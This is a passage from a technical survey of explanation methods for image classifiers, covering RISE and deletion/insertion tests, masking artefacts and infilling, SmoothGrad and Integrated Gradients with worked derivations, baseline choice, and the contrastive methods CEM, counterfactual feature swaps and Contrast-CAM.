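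The tests may favour RISE because, like RISE, they measure how the output changes when parts of the picture are missing. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) makes a similar point about language models. It notes that Value Zeroing, which scores features by the effect of setting them to zero, should in theory get the best possible deletion and insertion scores if the tests track the change in probability. The paper instead records how often the prediction changes as 5% of the text is removed at a time.

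RISE did less well in the pointing game, a test that involves no masking and checks whether the highest point of the heat map lies inside a box a person drew around the object. With VGG-16, RISE scored 87.3% on PASCAL VOC, and the next best method scored 80.0%. With ResNet-50, CAM beat RISE by 90.6% to 88.9% on PASCAL VOC and by 58.4% to 55.6% on MSCOCO, a harder dataset. CAM needs only one forward pass and no change to ResNet-50's architecture, so RISE's thousands of queries brought no benefit here.

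Insertion scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) tested four networks on 2,000 ImageNet pictures. RISE again had the highest insertion scores, between 0.44 and 0.55. The sliding square, which came fairly close to RISE in the tests by Petsiuk and colleagues, scored below 0.16 on every network and did worse than a random baseline on three of them. Different settings, such as the size of the square or the picture from which insertion starts, probably explain much of the discrepancy.

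Deletion and insertion can also favour different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) observes that spread-out maps do better on insertion, and uses this to explain why RISE does well on that metric. The paper prefers deletion because the first steps stay close to the original picture, whereas insertion in its tests starts from a black one. This argument is reasonable, though the paper's own method does best on deletion. *Unifying VXAI* lists a simple check for any map, which is whether removing the most important features first lowers the score faster than removing the least important first.

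### Masked pictures as off-distribution inputs

The main objection to RISE, and to both tests, is that masked pictures are off-distribution. A network trained on ordinary photographs has not learned how to handle dark or grey areas, so its score may fall because of the mask rather than the missing content. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if an oval area is restored to a plain background, the network may classify it as a balloon, so their insertion test starts from a blurred picture.

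In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019), a ResNet-50 classified a photograph as a freight car with probability 0.832. The probability fell to 0.391 when a grey square covered part of the car, and to 0.003 when LIME greyed out random regions but left the car visible. Someone who attributed these drops to the missing content would conclude that the background mattered more than the car.

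They also made 100,000 masked copies of 200 pictures the way LIME does. The network assigned about 20.5% of the copies to just three of its 1,000 classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-woods, a mushroom. The masks seem to have added false evidence, since grey regions between fragments of a photograph look like a puzzle. In a test with a square 53 pixels wide, the probability changed by 0.09 on average even when the square was outside the box around the object.

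*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that blacking out pixels pushes predictions towards unrelated classes and makes it harder for the network to use what is still visible. As a result, LIME's explanations were indistinguishable from random ones.

These experiments did not test RISE, whose masks have no sharp edges. RISE also averages over thousands of masks, which should cancel some of the oddities of individual masks. If masking multiplied every output by the same factor, RISE would still rank the regions correctly, but the effect of a mask can depend on which parts it hides, and averaging does not remove an effect that recurs whenever a certain part is hidden. A typical copy is about half hidden, so the map describes how the network responds to half-hidden pictures, which may differ from how it responds to the full picture. Anyone who can detect half-hidden pictures could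 probably hide a network's bias from RISE, as Slack and colleagues did with LIME.

### Blurring and generative infilling

Blurring avoids sharp edges and large grey areas, but it may remove too little. Agarwal and Nguyen tested both blurring and greying out the area inside the bird's outline in 1,000 pictures of birds. A network that had classified 92.3% of the originals correctly still recognised 26.4% of the birds after blurring and 13.3% after greying out, since the outline was still visible. After they blurred the whole of each picture in a separate set of 2,000, the correct class still had an average probability of 0.32. A heat map based on blurring can therefore miss a region if the network still recognises its contents when they are blurred.

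Another approach is to fill the masked area with realistic content from a generative model. In the bird test, generated backgrounds reduced accuracy to 8.9%. Random noise reduced it further, to 4.4%, but this may be because the noise itself causes errors.

Agarwal and Nguyen then used generated content instead of grey in the sliding square and LIME. On ImageNet, the deletion score improved from 0.200 to 0.177 for the sliding square and from 0.136 to 0.117 for LIME. On pictures of places, the grey square scored 0.256, worse than the 0.215 of random heat maps, and infilling improved its score to 0.194. These are useful gains, although the deletion test blanks out pixels, which produces off-distribution pictures. With infilling, LIME's maps also varied less between runs overall, though the grey version was steadier on some pictures, mostly of birds and medium-sized objects.

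The generator can also make mistakes. When Agarwal and Nguyen hid the background and left the bird, it filled the background with feathers and beaks. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a newer generator, Stable Diffusion, to test whether replacing the marked regions changes the prediction to the network's second choice. It leaves out classes that the generator cannot draw and never replaces more than 50% of a picture, because beyond that the generator often just adds an object of the second class. RISE hides about 50% on average, so many of its masks would exceed this limit. Infilling would also be slow, taking about 27 minutes for 8,000 copies at the 0.2 seconds per picture that Agarwal and Nguyen report.

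Recent papers disagree about how far infilling solves the problem. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) says infilled pictures stay in-distribution. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) cites evidence that generated content can be off-distribution and that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. The more cautious view seems right, given the mistakes with feathers and beaks, though newer generators probably make fewer.

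A version of RISE with infilling would be explicit, at least under the 2022 definition, because it would need a separate network to generate its explanations. Its map would depend partly on how that network fills in the masked regions.

Other replies don't need a generator. In vision transformers, the user can leave out the hidden patches entirely, though this requires control over how the network processes the picture. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* found that doing so substantially reduces the bias. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* compares its results with those from deleting the same amount at random, which helps separate the effect of a particular part from the effect of deleting anything at all. Some researchers retrain the network on pictures with parts removed, but then they are testing a different network.

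For language models, *ICE* (2026) compares several ways of removing words, because each creates different artefacts. Deleting the words leaves unnatural text, and replacing them with words from other examples may introduce hints about the answer. An explanation that scores well under both methods is less likely to owe its score to either artefact. Comparing methods is probably the most practical approach for users who can query a model but not inspect it, although it multiplies the number of queries.

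### The COVID-19 scan

AlRegib and Prabhushankar use the COVID-19 scan to argue that deletion and insertion can fail. The Grad-CAM and Causal-CAM maps both missed the diseased region, but the network's confidence was higher with the Causal-CAM mask. Causal-CAM therefore got the better deletion and insertion scores, even though its map would mislead a doctor looking for the disease.

Petsiuk and colleagues designed the tests to measure how well a map shows what the network relies on, so a faithful map should score well even if the network relied on the wrong part of the scan. That is a failure only if the tests are supposed to measure medical correctness.

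But the example involves only one patient and two maps, and the network's confidence may have depended on the shape of the visible area. A more direct test would hide only the diseased region, preferably with several kinds of fill, and check whether the prediction changes. If the prediction stayed the same each time, that would be better evidence that the network did not need the region.

### Altering a picture, a patient or a rock

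RISE can intervene on biomedical images because it only needs to change pixels, contrary to Prabhushankar and AlRegib's claim that interventions may not be possible on such images. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* cites studies that make more realistic changes, removing tumours from medical images or replacing lesions with healthy-looking tissue.

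Changing the scan is enough to test how the network responds, because the scan is its only input. Changing the patient would matter for a question about the disease, such as what the tumour does to the tissue around it. A generated healthy scan may differ from the one the patient would have had without the tumour, but it still shows how the network responds to a tumour-free scan.

A user can also run RISE on the seismic images from the Netherlands, but realistic infilling would be harder than for most photographs. A fault is a break along which rock has moved, so a convincing image without it would have to realign the layers on either side as well as fill the crack.

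Physical changes are a problem for ordinary photographs too. Agarwal and Nguyen point out that removing an object from a scene while keeping everything else unchanged is impractical in most applications. The main difference with biomedical and seismic images is that a doctor or a geologist has to judge whether an altered image is realistic.

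## SmoothGrad: averaging gradients over noisy copies

SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of a picture, computes the gradient for each copy and averages the results. Like RISE, it needs altered pictures, but it uses the network's gradients instead of its outputs. It is therefore the only gradient-based method classed as interventionist in AlRegib and Prabhushankar's 2022 table. *VOICE*, by Prabhushankar and AlRegib, lists it among gradient-based methods without mentioning this exception.

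### How SmoothGrad works

The simplest gradient heat map shows the gradient of a class's logit with respect to each pixel. These maps usually look noisy, with bright pixels scattered across the picture. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested that this happens because the gradient fluctuates sharply with tiny changes to the picture. They moved step by step from one picture to a second that a person could not tell apart from the first. The network classified every picture along the way correctly, but the gradient for a single pixel changed considerably.

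Their remedy is to average the gradient over the neighbourhood of the picture:

1. Add Gaussian noise to every pixel. The noise has an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ.
2. Run the network on the noisy copy and backpropagate the logit of the class to the pixels.
3. Repeat this n times and average the gradients.

Smilkov and colleagues recommend setting σ to 10–20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values, though the best level depends on the picture. They saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies, so SmoothGrad takes about 50 forward and 50 backward passes, compared with thousands of forward passes for RISE. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which maps the pixels of a training picture that influenced a later prediction, still uses similar settings, with 5–20% noise and about 50 copies.

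### The evidence from Smilkov and colleagues

Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye because they had no correct maps for comparison. They inspected a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but often failed on images with a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most.

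A map that marks the whole object looks better to a person, but this is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the network may have relied on scattered pixels. Smilkov and colleagues raise this possibility, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still treats the question as open.

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" also found that training a network on noisy pictures made its gradient maps sharper, and that combining this training with SmoothGrad gave the most coherent maps. As with CAM, however, these maps describe the retrained network rather than the original.

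The added noise can also cause errors. If a pixel is black, half of the random draws make it darker than black, which is impossible in a real picture. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad's maps to such values, and puts the proportion at up to 12.6%.

### The gradient of a smoothed function

Averaging can produce a nonzero gradient where the original gradient is zero. For example, the function f(x) = max(0, x − 1) is zero up to x = 1 and then rises with a slope of 1, so its gradient at x = 0.9 is 0. If we add Gaussian noise ε with a standard deviation of 0.5 to this input, the gradient at the noisy input is 1 when ε is greater than 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Since 0.1 is 0.2 standard deviations, ε exceeds it with a probability of about 0.42, so the averaged gradient is about 0.42.

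The result depends on the amount of noise:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Averaged gradient at x = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.46 |

The averaged gradient is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of f. Define the smoothed function as the average output over the noise:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)] = ∫ f(x + e) p(e) de,

where E means the average and p is the probability density of the noise. If f has no jumps, differentiating inside the integral gives

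f_σ′(x) = ∫ f′(x + e) p(e) de = E[f′(x + ε)].

The right-hand side is the quantity that SmoothGrad estimates. With many inputs, the same argument applies to each one separately. It no longer holds if the program takes the absolute value of each gradient before averaging, since gradients of +1 and −1 would then average to 1 instead of 0. (Smilkov and colleagues use absolute values for photographs, because a dark ball on a light background and a light ball on a dark one have gradients of opposite sign.)

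SmoothGrad therefore describes f_σ exactly and f only approximately. In the example, a small enough change to x = 0.9 has no effect on f, but SmoothGrad gives a slope of 0.42. This slope is useful for understanding the neighbourhood of x but misleading about the point itself. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* similarly argues that methods such as Grad-CAM produce smoother explanations by replacing the network with a surrogate, which makes the explanations less faithful, and it measures the resulting "explanation gap".

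### Estimating the same quantity from outputs alone

The smoothed gradient can also be written without any gradient of f. Substituting u = x + e gives

f_σ(x) = ∫ f(u) p(u − x) du.

Now x appears only in the density. For Gaussian noise, the derivative of p(u − x) with respect to x is p(u − x)(u − x)/σ². Since u − x is the noise,

f_σ′(x) = E[ε f(x + ε)] / σ².

This is the average of the noise times the output, divided by the variance of the noise. In the example, the average of ε f(0.9 + ε) is about 0.105, and 0.105/0.25 = 0.42, as before.

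Someone who can see only the network's outputs could therefore estimate SmoothGrad's map by recording the outputs for noisy copies of the picture. Researchers in optimisation use the same formula when they have no access to gradients. *From Cursed to Competitive* (2026) uses a version that subtracts f(x) from each noisy output. Because the noise averages zero, this doesn't change the estimate's average, and it usually makes the estimate less variable.

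However, the black-box estimate takes far more queries. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and each query returns only one number that depends on all of them. If the network were linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere, and SmoothGrad would get it exactly from one noisy copy. The black-box estimate, even with f(x) subtracted, would need about 15 million queries to reduce the typical error to 10% of the gradient's length. It is more practical for records with a few dozen features.

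### Agreement with a variant of LIME

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME give the same explanation in expectation, meaning on average over infinitely many altered copies. Their variant, C-LIME, also fits a linear model to the network's outputs for altered inputs. It differs from ordinary LIME in several ways:

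- It adds Gaussian noise to continuous features, while LIME switches regions on and off.
- It gives every altered copy the same weight.
- It allows only linear models and has no complexity penalty.

If both methods use the same noise, both give

Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)),

where a is the noisy input and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. With a single input, this is the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input, which is the usual formula for the slope of a regression line. The derivation above explains why SmoothGrad gives the same result, since the covariance equals E[ε f(x + ε)] when the noise averages zero.

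In the example, C-LIME fits the line 0.15 + 0.42(a − 0.9), whose slope, 0.42, is the value SmoothGrad gives. As with LIME, the user can also check how well the line fits. It predicts 0.15 at the original input, where f is 0, and its R² is about 0.67.

The theorem is stated for any function, but its proof uses Stein's lemma, which applies only to functions without jumps. Suppose the output were 0 below x = 1 and 1 above it. The gradient would be zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist, so SmoothGrad would give 0, while C-LIME would give a slope of 0.78 at x = 0.9. The logits of ordinary neural networks have no jumps, so the theorem holds for them, but it would fail for a decision tree or a system that returns only a class label.

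Agarwal and colleagues also worked out how many copies n are enough for each method to come within a distance t of its expected answer, except with a small probability δ. For SmoothGrad,

n ≥ C (G/t)² ln(d/δ),

where d is the number of features, G is the largest possible length of the gradient and C is a constant that they do not specify. For C-LIME, with outputs between −1 and 1,

n ≥ C d ln(d/δ) / m²,

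where m is the smallest of tσ², tσ³/|x|, |x| and 1/σ², and |x| is the length of the input vector. The main difference is the extra factor of d. Take δ as 5% and keep everything else the same. Going from 15 features to the 150,528 values of a colour picture then multiplies SmoothGrad's bound by about 2.6 and C-LIME's by about 26,000.

In the experiments, SmoothGrad and C-LIME agreed after about 100 altered copies, far fewer than the bounds suggest. But the networks had only ten units per hidden layer, and the data had only 2, 11 or 15 features. C-LIME would need many more copies for the pixels of a photograph, because a linear model with 150,528 weights and an intercept needs at least 150,529 copies to have a unique fit.

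The result also does not cover LIME as people normally use it on images, where it greys out regions. Greying out a region is a large change in one direction, while Gaussian noise changes each pixel a little in either direction, so the two can lead to different explanations.

### Where SmoothGrad belongs

SmoothGrad is interventionist under both the 2022 and the 2024 definitions, because it cannot produce its map from the original picture alone. The definitions concern what a method requires, not the reason for it, so SmoothGrad qualifies even if the noise is only a way of calculating an average. It does differ from RISE, which hides part of a picture to find out how the network performs without it. SmoothGrad removes nothing in particular and does not compare outputs before and after adding noise.

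The label is also informative because SmoothGrad shares some weaknesses of other interventionist methods. Its noisy copies may be off-distribution. Enough noise can change the prediction, so that SmoothGrad averages gradients from pictures that the network misclassifies. For example, VGG-16 classified the noisy photograph of a dog and a cat as "coral reef". An attack like the one on LIME could probably also hide a bias from SmoothGrad by detecting the noise.

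SmoothGrad is also non-explicit, because it never has to build the smoothed function f_σ that approximates the network. C-LIME is explicit because it builds a linear model, even though the two methods estimate the same numbers.

The same can happen with the second distinction. A user could estimate a plain gradient by changing one pixel slightly and dividing the change in output by the change in the pixel. This procedure is interventionist, while backpropagation is not, because it computes the same gradient from the unaltered picture. Both distinctions classify the procedure that produces an explanation, so methods in different categories can produce the same explanation.

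### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, is not among the 17 methods in the 2022 table. It also averages gradients over altered inputs, but these lie on a straight path from a baseline x′ to the input x. For pictures, the baseline is often black, so the altered inputs are darker copies of the original. The attribution for input i is

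A_i = (x_i − x_i′) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over a number of steps.

Integrated gradients deals with saturation, where a feature has a large effect overall but its gradient at the input is close to zero. Take g(x) = min(x, 1) at x = 2, with a baseline of 0. The gradient at x = 2 is zero. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1. SmoothGrad with a standard deviation of 0.5 would give an average gradient of only about 0.02, because few noisy copies fall below x = 1, where the function slopes.

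The attribution of 1 also equals g(2) − g(0). In general, the attributions for all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, provided that the gradient exists along the path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that this can fail for networks with ReLU or max functions. For max(x₁, x₂), for example, the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along the line x₁ = x₂, where the gradient does not exist.

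Integrated Gradients is interventionist because it needs the gradients at altered inputs. The case is clearer than for SmoothGrad because, by completeness, the attributions sum to the difference between the outputs for the original picture and the baseline.

For some networks, however, a non-interventionist calculation gives the same map without the altered pictures. If a ReLU network has no biases, halving every pixel value halves every activation, and the same units stay active. The gradient of a logit is then the same at every step from a black baseline, so a pixel's attribution is its value times its gradient in the original picture.

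*Back to the Baseline* (2025) has a related result for linear models. When the deletion test replaces pixels with zero, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and the sliding square all get the best possible score, because they all rank pixels by how much zeroing each one lowers the output. For pixel i, this is w_i x_i, where w_i is the pixel's weight. Only gradient times input can compute this ranking without altering the input.

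### The choice of baseline

The explanation compares the input with a baseline, so changing the baseline can change the attributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second changes along the path. Both results are correct, since each explains the change in output from a different baseline.

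As with LIME's fill-in colour, a pixel that already matches the baseline gets zero attribution even if the network depends on it. With a black baseline, the map for a black ball on a white background would leave the ball unmarked.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measured the effect of the baseline on 500 ImageNet pictures with a ResNet-18. The scores below are insertion minus deletion, so higher is better. The other two methods replace the straight path with a different one.

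| Method | Zero | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The score for ordinary Integrated Gradients nearly doubled when a blurred copy replaced the zero baseline. The paper's proposed spectral method varied least. But these scores can't establish which baseline is best, because the deletion and insertion tests also need a fill-in. *Back to the Baseline* shows that the choice of fill-in can change which method scores best, even for linear models. For example, the set of four best methods changes when the fill-in is random noise instead of zero.

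Having to choose a baseline can be an advantage, because the baseline determines which question the explanation answers. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) makes this argument but warns against baselines that never occur in reality, such as the average state of a system with many variables. The paper applied Integrated Gradients to the Lorenz system, a simple model of chaotic motion with three variables, using the average state as the baseline. All three variables seemed to matter little near the centre of the system's range. A state close to the baseline leaves little difference to explain, so this result need not mean that the model ignored the variables there.

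Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* that a neutral baseline should lie on the decision boundary, where the network scores the classes equally. They search for such points and pick one for each input. One aim is to give the sign of an attribution a clear meaning. For example, a doctor using a network that separates healthy people from people with Alzheimer's disease would want to know whether a larger hippocampus counts towards "healthy".

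They tested the idea only on low-dimensional synthetic data, and it may not transfer well to photographs. A change too small to see can alter a network's prediction, as with the image of a dog and cat that was classified as an airliner. A baseline on the boundary could therefore look almost identical to the original, and the attributions would explain the effect of an invisible change.

Another approach, Expected Gradients, averages over many baselines, usually drawn from the data distribution. *FRInGe* (2026) credits it with more stable results. But it requires other pictures as well as the input and the network, so it is explicit if "additional information" includes those pictures. Averaging also blends the comparisons with different baselines. In Sarpong and Commey's example, the average over the two baselines is ¼ for the first feature and ¾ for the second, which is not the right answer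 for either baseline.

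## Three answers to "Why P, rather than Q?"

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company that hires someone. One cause is that the person applied, but this does not explain why the company chose them over another applicant. Jacovi and colleagues call the actual event P the fact and the alternative Q the foil. For a classifier, P is the predicted class and Q is a contrast class.

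A contrastive explanation can leave out whatever P and Q have in common. A heat map for "spoonbill" may mark the bird's pink body, but flamingos are also pink, so this does not explain why the network did not predict "flamingo". Of the three methods below, one changes the picture, one uses parts of another picture, and one compares gradients.

### CEM: the smallest change that alters the prediction

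Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, introduced CEM, the Contrastive Explanations Method. Its explanations have two parts:

- A pertinent positive is a minimal set of features in the input that is enough by itself for the network to predict P.
- A pertinent negative is a minimal set of features missing from the input that would change the prediction if they were there.

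The terms "pertinent positive" and "pertinent negative" come from medicine and criminology. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no phlegm or chills probably has flu rather than pneumonia. The cough, cold and fever are pertinent positives, and the phlegm and chills are pertinent negatives.

For one white handwritten 3 on a black background, the pertinent positive is a set of white pixels that looks like a 3. The pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top, which would make the network predict 5 if it were added.

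CEM finds a pertinent negative by choosing the change δ that minimises

c · L(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²,

where L(δ) = max( y_P(x + δ) − max over i ≠ P of y_i(x + δ), −κ ).

- x is the original input. For a pertinent negative, δ may only add something to the background.
- y_i is the network's score for class i, so L is P's lead over its closest rival. CEM gains nothing more from L once the rival leads by κ.
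- ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes, which favours changing few pixels. ‖δ‖₂² is the sum of their squares, which discourages large changes.
- AE is an autoencoder, a second network trained to compress pictures and reconstruct them. It reconstructs ordinary digits well and strange pictures badly, so the last term keeps x + δ realistic.
- c, β and γ set the weight of each term.

The search for a pertinent positive is similar, except that δ may contain only parts of the original picture. The network receives δ alone as input, and P must score higher than every other class.

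For example, suppose only two background pixels matter and P's lead is 1 − 4a − 2b, where a and b are the amounts of brightness added to each. Without the ‖δ‖₁ term or the autoencoder, the smallest change that removes the lead is a = 0.2 and b = 0.1. With β = 0.1, the value Dhurandhar and colleagues used, the change is a = 0.21 and b = 0.08. If β is 0.5 or more, CEM changes only the first pixel, by 0.25. The number of pixels in the explanation therefore depends partly on β.

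In CEM, Q is whichever class takes the smallest change to reach, so the method answers "Why P, rather than the nearest alternative?" For example, when applied to a network that grades invoices for fraud risk, CEM showed that one medium-risk invoice was closer to high risk than to low risk. The user could choose Q if L used the score of one chosen class instead of the highest score among the other classes.

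CEM uses gradients to search for δ, with up to nine searches of 1,000 steps each. AlRegib and Prabhushankar's 2022 table still lists it as not gradient-based, which fits their definition because the gradients are not features in the explanation.

### How good are CEM's explanations?

Dhurandhar and colleagues asked experts to judge explanations for 45 of the invoices. The experts accepted 90.3% of CEM's pertinent positives, 86.6% of LIME's explanations and 88.2% of those from layerwise relevance propagation, which distributes the output score back through the network's layers. The gap between CEM and LIME is less than two invoices. The experts also accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives, for which the other methods had no equivalent. But they judged whether an explanation suited the classification, which tests plausibility, not faithfulness.

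In another test, the pertinent positives alone always kept the original prediction, and adding the pertinent negatives always changed it. CEM's search accepts only changes that have this effect, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the search worked.

Dhurandhar and colleagues also applied CEM to a network that uses brain scans to classify people as autistic or typical. The explanations for ten people agreed with earlier research on brain connectivity in autism. However, the network was only about 61% accurate on two groups of almost equal size. A network this inaccurate has probably learned only part of the real pattern, so agreement with the research is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to the network.

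### Is CEM explicit?

AlRegib and Prabhushankar classify CEM as explicit, probably because its autoencoder is a separate network. But the autoencoder is optional. Dhurandhar and colleagues used it only for the digits, because they had too few brain scans to train one and considered almost any combination of invoice features realistic. Without the autoencoder, CEM is non-explicit, though still interventionist, because it needs only the network, the input and a rule for which values count as "absent".

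For handwritten digits, the pertinent positives found with the autoencoder were thicker and easier to recognise than those found without it, and they contained all the pixels of the versions without it. For one 2, a small part of the tail was enough for the network to predict the digit, but the version with the autoencoder also included much of the curve. The autoencoder, which is the explicit component, therefore makes the explanation more readable but less minimal.

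"Absent" is easy to define for white digits on a black background. For colour photographs, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating the most common pixel value as absent. An object of that colour would then count as absent, much as Integrated Gradients gives no attribution to pixels that match the baseline.

### Swapping parts of two pictures

In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) let the user choose Q and supply a picture that the network classifies as Q. Their method finds which parts of the original picture, classified as P, to replace with parts of the second picture so that the network predicts Q. Given pictures of a crested auklet and a red-faced cormorant, it marked both beaks. Replacing the auklet's beak with the cormorant's would move the network's prediction towards cormorant.

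Let A and A′ be the activations of the last convolutional layer for the two pictures, with one list of numbers for each cell of the grid. The mixed activations are

A* = (1 − s) ∘ A + s ∘ ΠA′,

where s has a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep, Π rearranges the cells of the second picture, and ∘ means multiplication cell by cell. The aim is to find the fewest replacements for which the later layers predict Q when they receive A*.

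Trying every combination would take too long, so the method builds up the answer one swap at a time:

1. Run the network on both pictures and store the activations.
2. Try replacing each cell of the first picture with each cell of the second, and record the probability of Q.
3. Keep the swap that gives the highest probability.
4. Repeat with the remaining cells until the network predicts Q.

The first round tests 49 × 49 = 2,401 swaps on a 7 by 7 grid, but each test runs only the later layers. Goyal and colleagues also tried a faster version using gradient descent, which found the same swap about 80% of the time.

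On a VGG-16 that recognises 200 species of birds, the method took an average of 7.4 swaps to change the prediction when Q was a random species and 5.3 when Q was a similar one, or about 15% and 11% of the grid.

A contrastive explanation should change when Q changes. Goyal and colleagues tested this by changing the second picture and checking whether the most important cell in the first picture stayed the same. It did 78% of the time when the new second picture showed the same species as the old one, and 42% of the time when it showed a different species. The explanation therefore depends on Q, but not too heavily on which picture of Q the user supplies.

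The swaps fell on the birds 97% of the time but matched the same body part in both pictures only 20% of the time. In one case, the second bird's legs replaced the first bird's head. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) require the two regions to show the same part and draw on several pictures of Q. They report that their explanations were 27% more consistent in this sense than a competing method's, and about ten times faster to compute. Such explanations are easier to understand, but the restriction could hide a fault that someone checking the network would want to know about, such as accepting legs in place of a head.

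### Does the swap alter the input?

This method swaps activations rather than pixels, although AlRegib and Prabhushankar call it interventionist because it needs "parts of the input image substituted by another". Goyal and colleagues paste image patches together only to show readers what a swap might look like, and the method never runs the network on these composites. The network might not even predict Q for a composite, because the grid cells do not correspond exactly to patches of pixels.

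The network receives only two unaltered pictures, so the method is non-interventionist under a strict reading of the definition, but it does intervene inside the network. The mixed activations may be unlike any that a real picture would produce, so the method has a problem similar to that of off-distribution inputs.

The 2022 table also lists the method as implicit, but under the 2024 wording the second picture counts as additional information. In some tests, Goyal and colleagues also used labels for the birds' attributes and body parts to find similar species and poses. A strict reading therefore reverses both classifications, making the method explicit and non-interventionist.

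### Teaching people to recognise birds

Goyal and colleagues also tested whether their explanations help people learn. They recruited 26 graduate students studying machine learning. In each session, a student practised telling two species apart on nine pictures, then classified five more from memory. The groups differed only in the feedback students received after a wrong answer during practice.

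| Feedback after a mistake | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only that the answer was wrong | 71.09% |
| Grad-CAM heat map | 74.29% |
| Counterfactual explanation | 78.77% |

The evidence for this order, which Goyal and colleagues hoped for, is weak. Counterfactual explanations beat plain feedback at a confidence level of only 87%, while researchers usually ask for at least 95%. They beat Grad-CAM at a level of 51%, so the study provides almost no evidence that they teach better than heat maps. In a smaller study of nine people with no knowledge of machine learning, accuracy was 61.7% without explanations and 72.4% with counterfactual ones. Goyal and colleagues say that the comparison with heat maps needs further study.

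### Contrast-CAM: a gradient for the difference

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) introduced Contrast-CAM, which needs only the original picture and the name of a class. It follows the same steps as Grad-CAM but backpropagates a loss between P and Q instead of P's logit. For a picture of a spoonbill, Grad-CAM marked the body, while Contrast-CAM with Q = flamingo marked the neck, which is longer and S-shaped in flamingos.

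The loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. With Q as the target label, this is J = −log p_Q, where p_Q is the probability of Q. Its gradient with respect to an activation A is

∂J/∂A = Σ_i p_i ∂y_i/∂A − ∂y_Q/∂A,

where the sum runs over all the classes. If α_k^i is Grad-CAM's weight for feature map k and class i, the contrastive weight is therefore

α_k = Σ_i p_i α_k^i − α_k^Q.

When the network gives P a probability near 1, this is close to α_k^P − α_k^Q, the difference between the Grad-CAM weights for the two classes. A feature that supports both classes equally then gets a weight near zero.

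Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a bull mastiff and a cat probabilities of 0.8 for "bull mastiff", 0.1 for "boxer" and 0.1 for "tiger cat". One feature map responds to the dog's face, another to its heavy jowls and a third to the cat. Their Grad-CAM weights, in that order, are 2, 2 and −1 for "bull mastiff", 2, −1 and −1 for "boxer", and −1, 0 and 3 for "tiger cat". The table shows the weights in four heat maps, each of which marks the features with positive weights.

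| Feature | Grad-CAM | Contrast-CAM, Q = boxer | Contrast-CAM, Q = P | Counterfactual-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's face | 2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −2 |
| Heavy jowls | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Cat | −1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

With Q = boxer, Contrast-CAM mostly marks the jowls. It also marks the cat slightly, because the cat is evidence against a boxer. AlRegib and Prabhushankar describe much the same result for a real photograph, where the jowls and the cat kept the network from predicting a boxer.

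The user can also set Q equal to P. The loss is then the one used in training, and the map marks whatever stops the network from being certain of P. Prabhushankar and colleagues found that the map marked the cat, as in the table.

Prabhushankar and colleagues offer only examples as evidence for Contrast-CAM. To explain why a car was classified as a convertible rather than a coupé, the method marked the roof. For an image of a dog, it marked the dog's face each time Q was a very different class, such as "golf ball" or "minibus". They found that the explanation for the dog was nearly the same for most of the 999 other ImageNet classes. Contrast-CAM is therefore most informative when P and Q are similar.

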